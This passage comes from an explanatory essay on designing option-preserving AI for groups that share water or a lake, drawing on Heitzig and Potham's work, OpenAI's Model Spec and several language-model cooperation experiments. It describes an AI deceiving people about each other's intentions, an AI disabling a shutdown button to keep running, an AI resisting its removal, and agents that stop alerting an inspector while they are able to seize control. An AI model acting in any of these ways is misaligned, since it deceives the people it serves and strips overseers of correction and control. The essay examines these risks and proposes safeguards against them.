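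Knowing what people want would help. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the AI starts without knowing people's goals, learns about them, and weights each possible goal by how likely people are to have it. Suppose it learns that Ana and Ben want a clear channel with probability 0.9 and a silted one with probability 0.1. The contract then raises the pair's power from log₂(0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 1²) to log₂(0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 1²), a gain of 3.1 bits. If their individual scores stay as they were, this gain exceeds the 2 bits they lose, even without giving it extra weight. But the AI has to infer goals again, and the risk of inferring the wrong ones was the main reason for preserving options.

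### Cooperation through deception

An AI that scores well when a group succeeds may look for shortcuts, such as deception. Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI might mislead people about each other's behaviour in a dilemma, but they have not tested whether it would.

In the case of the silted channel, the AI would have to persuade Ana that her digging makes Ben's more likely. If it told her only that Ben was going to dig, she would rather stay at home and let him do the work. If she thinks he will dig with probability *p* when she digs and *q* when she doesn't, she expects to do better by digging when *p* − *q* is more than one half. An AI could get both households to dig by convincing each that the other would copy its choice, and each would gain 1 point. The lie could last for years, because neither household would stay at home to test it.

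Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI for any difference between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts. The penalty would also give the AI a reason to share its predictions. A common measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the AI predicts a 50% chance that Ben will dig but persuades Ana that the chance is 90%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the lie would add 1 bit to the AI's score, the penalty must subtract more than about 1.9 bits per bit of divergence to deter it.

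The penalty must also cover beliefs about things that never happen. In the example, both households dig every year, so Ana's belief that Ben will dig is correct. She is wrong about what he would do if she stayed home.

If an honest AI can only inform people, the channel may stay silted. But the AI can also propose an enforceable contract, which gives Ana a true reason to expect Ben to dig.

### Counting options under legitimate rules

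All the designs so far treat a penalty as a loss that some benefit has to outweigh. A designer can instead change the baseline and count only the options a person has under a legitimate set of rules, including its penalties. Under that baseline, Ben has no option to keep his water after missing digging day, so he loses nothing when the association shuts his gate. A member who had dug would still lose an option if the association shut hers.

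This removes the inconsistency between judging a rule in advance and judging the penalty when it is due. The AI no longer has to predict that each penalty will be worthwhile.

But if the AI wrongly accepts a rule as legitimate, it won't count the harm the rule causes. During India's sterilisation campaign, people without a certificate could lose their rations. An AI that took the government's rules as its baseline would have recorded no loss. A safer design also counts losses against a baseline without the rule, and lets a reviewer inspect that second count. The baseline can also favour existing privileges. If upstream farmers have a traditional right to take water first, a reform that shares the water equally counts as a loss to them until the AI adopts the new rule.

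Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to follow social norms, so it would give some weight to established rules even if no one had declared them legitimate. But a norm can help most people and still be unfair to a minority, so the questions about consent, equality and appeal still need answers even when a norm is useful.

Somebody also has to decide which institutions count as legitimate, and a company may not want to. In March 2026, OpenAI gave a related reason for training its models to follow a chain of command instead of pursuing humanity's benefit on their own. It said that if models followed or refused instructions according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would have to settle moral questions for a very large number of people.

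### Leaving agreed penalties alone

A more modest design restricts only what the AI does. When a group imposes an agreed penalty, the AI doesn't have to help impose it, but it must not reopen the gate, help its user hide, or keep filing groundless appeals until the season is over.

A reviewer can check whether the AI met this duty by searching its record for interference, without estimating anybody's power. The AI still has to judge whether the penalty is legitimate, but a mistake does less damage than it would if the AI helped enforce the penalty.

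A group with this duty can also allow honest appeals, even if they sometimes let guilty people off. Suppose that Ben gains 1 point by staying at home and loses 4 if he goes a season without water, and that the association always catches him. The threat still deters him if a guilty member's appeal fails more than a quarter of the time.

The association should keep its own key to the gate so that it can still act if the AI refuses to help. Heitzig and Potham describe making the AI assume that it could stop working at any step. This might encourage such arrangements, because the AI would then have a reason to avoid making people depend on it.

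The duty also doesn't cover loopholes. If Ben's assistant finds him a lawful exemption before digging day, it isn't obstructing a penalty, because he has broken no rule. But if fifty assistants do the same, nobody digs. The designer therefore has to add the test from the fishing quota, in which the assistant evaluates an exemption as if everyone in the same position would get one.

### Committing before anyone defects

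An AI that only intends to leave penalties alone may reconsider when its user is about to lose his water as a penalty. It can prevent this by committing to leave them alone before it knows who will break the rule.

A credible commitment to allow exclusions solves the problem of the AI that runs the gates for only five seasons. Without it, the AI blocks every exclusion, the ten members stay at 2 bits each, and the seasonal sums total 3.125, where lower is better. If the commitment gives everyone 2.5 bits from the start and nobody defects, the total is 1.56. One exclusion raises it to 2.81, which is still better than having no commitment, but two raise it to 4.06, which is worse. The commitment is therefore worthwhile only if the threat of exclusion usually works.

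In Heitzig and Potham's world model, situations in which the AI has made different commitments count as different states, so the AI can predict that people will respond to a commitment. But their proof that the AI would choose to commit doesn't cover this case, because here the AI promises to allow a penalty it would otherwise block.

The main danger is that the AI will stand by while a group punishes an innocent person, or after a small faction has taken over the group. The commitment should therefore cover only penalties the group has announced, depend on a working appeals process, and expire on a set date unless members renew it. People also need a reason to trust the commitment, and they have little if Ben can switch to a different assistant the morning after he defects.

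The AI should also commit to letting the group remove it. Heitzig and Potham find that their AI would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy the AI, because destruction would end its help permanently. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI active and 90 with it paused. The AI leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press the button less than about once in eleven steps. Their analysis concerns one person, but an AI with the same objective could have a similar reason to resist a village that voted to stop using it.

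### What AI companies tell their assistants

Today's general-purpose assistants mainly follow instructions, so they are not option-preserving AIs. But their developers face a similar choice when a user wants help getting round a shared rule. Google DeepMind's 2024 report on AI assistants described alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. By that account, an assistant is misaligned if it favours its user too much at society's expense.

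OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. The October 2025 version already aimed to prevent serious harm "to users or others" (OpenAI, 2025). The company revised it on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

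Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values behind the revision: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to preserving options. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social norms.

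*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new text also warns against substituting the model's judgment for the user's. A model should point out consequences that the user may have overlooked, but the user decides. The revision also makes controlling side effects a default that users can explicitly override, which they could not do before.

Suppose Ben asks such a model for three kinds of help with the water association. If he has good grounds to appeal against a penalty, the model should help him. If he wants to break the lock on his gate, it should refuse, since Mowshowitz notes that the revised text puts more emphasis on preventing lawbreaking. If he wants a legal loophole to avoid his dues, the values conflict. The model would probably mention the effect on his neighbours, then help him if he insisted.

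That answer is reasonable for one user, but it could ruin the association if every member got the same help. A model is supposed to account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and OpenAI could interpret this to include what happens when many users make the same request. A worked example would help, because Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers and teaching little about hard cases.

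Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A model with good character might recognise that a lawful loophole is unfair to the neighbours. But its response might be harder to predict, and a penalty deters people only if they expect the group to be able to impose it.

Written guidance is also weak evidence of how assistants behave. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America.

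### Matching designs to situations

The duty not to obstruct penalties, together with the test for loopholes, is probably the best starting point for a household assistant in an association with fair rules. The duty requires no weights, and a reviewer can check whether the assistant follows it. Collective power is safer as a measure for a reviewer to look at than as something the AI maximises, at least until somebody finds a way to weight it that doesn't also reward cartels.

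| Situation | Design to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A lake or pasture that users can deplete | Longer horizon with a model of how people respond, counting every user | Whether this group has behaved as the model predicts |
| An assistant whose actions affect bystanders | Adding up everyone's options | How much the user loses, and whether users switch to another assistant |
| A dam or other project that needs several people | Collective power, reported next to each member's score | Whether outsiders or a minority pay for the gain |
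| An association with established, fair rules | Counting options under those rules | Losses under a second count that leaves the rules out |
| A personal assistant whose user faces an agreed penalty | Duty not to obstruct, with honest appeals allowed | Loopholes that would ruin the group if everyone used them |
| An AI that operates the gates itself | Advance commitment to let agreed penalties stand | Appeals, an expiry date, and the group's power to remove the AI |
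| A treaty between states that could destroy each other | Counting both sides' restraint together, while protecting each side's ability to survive betrayal | Whether inspectors would discover cheating in time |
| A rule imposed without consent or appeal | Keep protecting the individual | Whether the people bound by the rule would accept it in a free vote |

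## Trying the design on groups

Once a designer has chosen an AI that leaves agreed penalties alone, or one that counts collective power, the next step is to test it on a group. The cheapest way to start is with simulated people, played by language models, who share a lake or pay into a common fund. Researchers have run many such games since 2024. Almost none included an option-preserving AI, but they show how to build a trial and how its results can mislead.

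### Paying into a common fund

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same choice as Gürerk's players, between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, and their prompts gave them no goal. In each round, an agent could contribute up to 20 tokens to its group's fund, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally. In the sanctioning group, an agent could then spend a token to give another member 1 token or take away 3. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed all 20 tokens, and 40 if nobody contributed or punished.

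| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

The last three rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned harder, so reasoning alone probably doesn't explain free-riding, though the high-effort version had only one run. The high-effort version also earned less than if nobody had contributed, because punishment destroyed more than 10 of the about 47.5 tokens its contributions would have brought each agent.

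Newer models free-ride even without long reasoning if their instructions are selfish. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, and the models defected when they had no way to commit. In their three-player game, each player gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if none do, while a lone free-rider gets 2. Even the older GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in this game, although it always gave more than 5 tokens in the earlier experiment. The games differ in other ways, but the instruction probably accounts for much of the change.

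The choice of model matters just as much. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. An upgrade can undo a good result. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, but GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3% of the time. Cooperation by Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. All these models are now at least a generation old, and a designer would have to repeat any trial after each upgrade.

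### Rewarding the whole group

One possible solution is to train agents on the group's success. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine copies, and rewarded every copy for what the organisation achieved. They then tested the model on games it hadn't been trained on, with 30 runs for each of ten stages of training.

In a public goods game without punishment, contributions peaked at 81% of what the agents had, fell to 31% later in training, and recovered to only about half. With punishment, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. In another game, eight hunters each chose between a guaranteed 4 tokens and a more valuable stag that takes six hunters to catch. The share who chose the stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the hunters focused on the risk that others would not turn up, and their use of selfish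 language did not increase.

A third game put eight agents in an underwater habitat with too little air, where two had to leave for the other six to live. The crew could draw lots, but nobody had to obey the result. In 2 of 30 runs at the last stage of training, most of those drawn refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out.

The collective reward was for completed work, whereas a designer might add a term for collective power to an option-preserving AI. These results are still a reason to doubt that such a term would remove the need for penalties and binding promises.

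### Sharing a lake

Experiments on shared resources began with simpler learning programs. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues trained two agents whose only objective was to collect apples in a grid. Each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game, and the agents fired more often when apples were scarce.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) replaced these learners with language models in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a model draw on a shared resource, such as a lake, and talk between harvests. Even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Talking helped, and so did adding a sentence to the prompt. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that this sentence warned each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The warning is close to the test for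 loopholes, which also considers what happens if everyone does the same.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let the agents write binding laws as short programs and pass them by majority vote. Five agents fished for up to 12 rounds, and whatever they left doubled, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needed 7 units a round, and starved and dropped out if its catch and savings fell short. Eight models played five runs each. With a full lake of 100 units, groups reached the end without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% with them, though the difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

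In the harshest version, the sustainable catch shrank to 28 units, enough for four agents but not five, and laws made almost no difference. Across all versions, 17% of proposed laws exiled a named member, but only 1.6% of those passed.

Rehm then had agents vote on one exile law in two forms. They approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the person who would be exiled immediately, and 55% of the time when the exile would happen in some future crisis. These agents were voters rather than guardians, but an option-preserving AI could show the same inconsistency if it accepts a rule in advance and then blocks the penalty when it is due. A trial should therefore test the AI's judgment both when the rule is proposed and when the penalty is due.

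Exile was also a poor remedy. When Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 units, survival in the harshest version rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and the groups that survived nearly always kept all five members. If a trial offers exile as the only remedy, we can't tell an AI that looks for a gentler remedy from one that lets the group fail.

### What the agents were pursuing

| Experiment | Objective of the AI agents | Shared resource, common fund or penalties |
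|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No stated goal | Yes |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Their own points, as instructed | Yes |
| Rehm | Ordinary instructions in a fishing game | Yes |
| Zarov and colleagues | Training reward for the organisation's work | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | One user's empowerment, or the sum of the user's and a bystander's | No |
| Heitzig and Potham (2025) | One person's long-term power | No |

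Only the last two experiments had an AI with an option-preserving objective, and neither included a task that needed two people. There seems to be no experiment in which such an AI guards the members of a group that shares a resource or imposes penalties. The language-model games provide evidence about simulated villagers, but little about an AI that guards them.

Language models could play the villagers in the missing experiment, and the computing required should not be an obstacle. Training one of Yang and colleagues' assistants took about three minutes on a single graphics card, though running a village of language models would take more computing.

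### Villagers who respond to penalties

Before adding the AI, a designer should run the village without it and check that penalties matter there. In the game with two groups, GPT-4o used rewards and almost never punished. In a village of such agents, an AI that blocked every penalty would change almost nothing and look harmless.

With other models, the same AI would look helpful. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had small open models play almost the same punishment game as Herrmann and colleagues' students, in groups of four for ten rounds. People usually contribute more when they can punish, but four of the nine models that allowed a comparison had lower final contributions with punishment than without it, by as much as 53% of what an agent had.

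The agents may also punish the wrong people, or punish for the wrong reasons. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that high contributors attracted more punishment in some versions, while a larger model tended to punish low contributors. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round, so these villagers would not take revenge as people do.

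Some agents may cooperate out of habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game that can detect this. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total is below 120, they lose whatever they have left with probability *p*. A group whose members each give 2 every round reaches the target, and everyone keeps 20. If nobody gives, each keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average, so reaching the target is better only if *p* is above one half. Agents that give just as much when *p* is 10% as when it is 90% are ignoring the risk, and may ignore penalties too.

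More capable models respond to how their partners treat them. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

### Three versions of the same village

Suppose eight villagers fish a lake under a quota and clear a channel, which takes six of them. They can shut the gate of anyone who stays at home, and a farm downstream gets the water they leave. The designer runs each village three times from the same starting point: without an AI, with an AI that guards each villager's options separately, and with the revised design. In the version without an AI, a villager holds the key to the gates. Otherwise nobody could shut them, and both designs would look better than they are by comparison.

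A fourth version, with an ordinary assistant that follows instructions, would show whether a change comes from the objective or from having any AI. The designer should also vary how many villagers have an assistant, because one exemption from the quota may do little damage but eight would empty the lake. In some villages, the designer should add or remove the AI halfway through, as Fehr and Gächter did with punishment in their experiment, to see how the same villagers react.

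Villagers influence each other, so each village counts as one observation however many people live in it. The designer needs roughly 80 villages per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the share of villages that clear the channel drops from 80% to 60%. The designer should also decide before the trial how large a drop would rule a design out.

| What to record | Warning sign |
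|---|---|
| Each villager's options in bits, calculated the same way in every version | The average rises while the village finishes fewer joint projects |
| Joint projects started and finished | Projects often fail for want of one or two people |
| Fish left after each season | Catches hold up while the stock shrinks |
| Penalties proposed, imposed, delayed and blocked, and whether the target had broken a rule | Absences increase after the AI blocks a penalty |
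| Agreements offered, signed, kept and abandoned | Fewer people sign, or more leave on the morning of the work |
| What villagers expect of each other | They cooperate because of false beliefs |
| Water reaching the farm downstream | The village gains only what the farm loses |

An absence of penalties doesn't show that a group is cooperating. Zarov and colleagues' agents also played a fishing game, in which they asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable quota and never reported anyone. But a village would also record no penalties if its members had given up proposing them because the AI always blocks them. The designer can tell these cases apart by adding a scripted villager who stays at home every spring and checking whether the others can still shut his gate.

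### How a trial can mislead

A short trial favours the AI that protects individual options, just as looking only two seasons ahead favoured free access to the lake. A known end date also distorts behaviour. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. The villagers should not know when the trial will end, unless the real AI will also have a fixed term.

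Simulated people may behave like real ones only at the beginning. Bin Tareaf found that eight of eleven models matched human contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. This is a serious weakness here because an AI that weakens an institution does so gradually, as members learn what they can get away with. The people in Yang and colleagues' grid never adapted, because they followed fixed route-planning programs.

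Small changes in wording can affect cooperation more than the choice of AI model. In Bin Tareaf's tests, reversing the order of the two listed actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation often fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. The designer should repeat the trial with several models, wordings and languages, and keep a design only if it does well in most of them.

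A design that helps a group but harms everyone else can pass a trial that includes no outsiders. When Zarov and colleagues divided eight agents into two teams, the agents never put more than 1% of the tokens into the fund that benefited both teams. Their model also became less willing to alert people outside the group. In a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, at least one agent contacted the independent inspector in every run at the first stage tested, but in at most 7% of runs at later stages. The trial therefore needs its own log of what the AI does, kept where the AI cannot edit it.

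Bin Tareaf concludes that simulated societies currently support only exploratory claims, so a design that passes in simulation should next be tested on small groups of people playing for money, over enough rounds for them to learn what the AI will block. It could then be tried in one real association that has agreed to the trial, keeps its own key to the gates and can switch the AI off.
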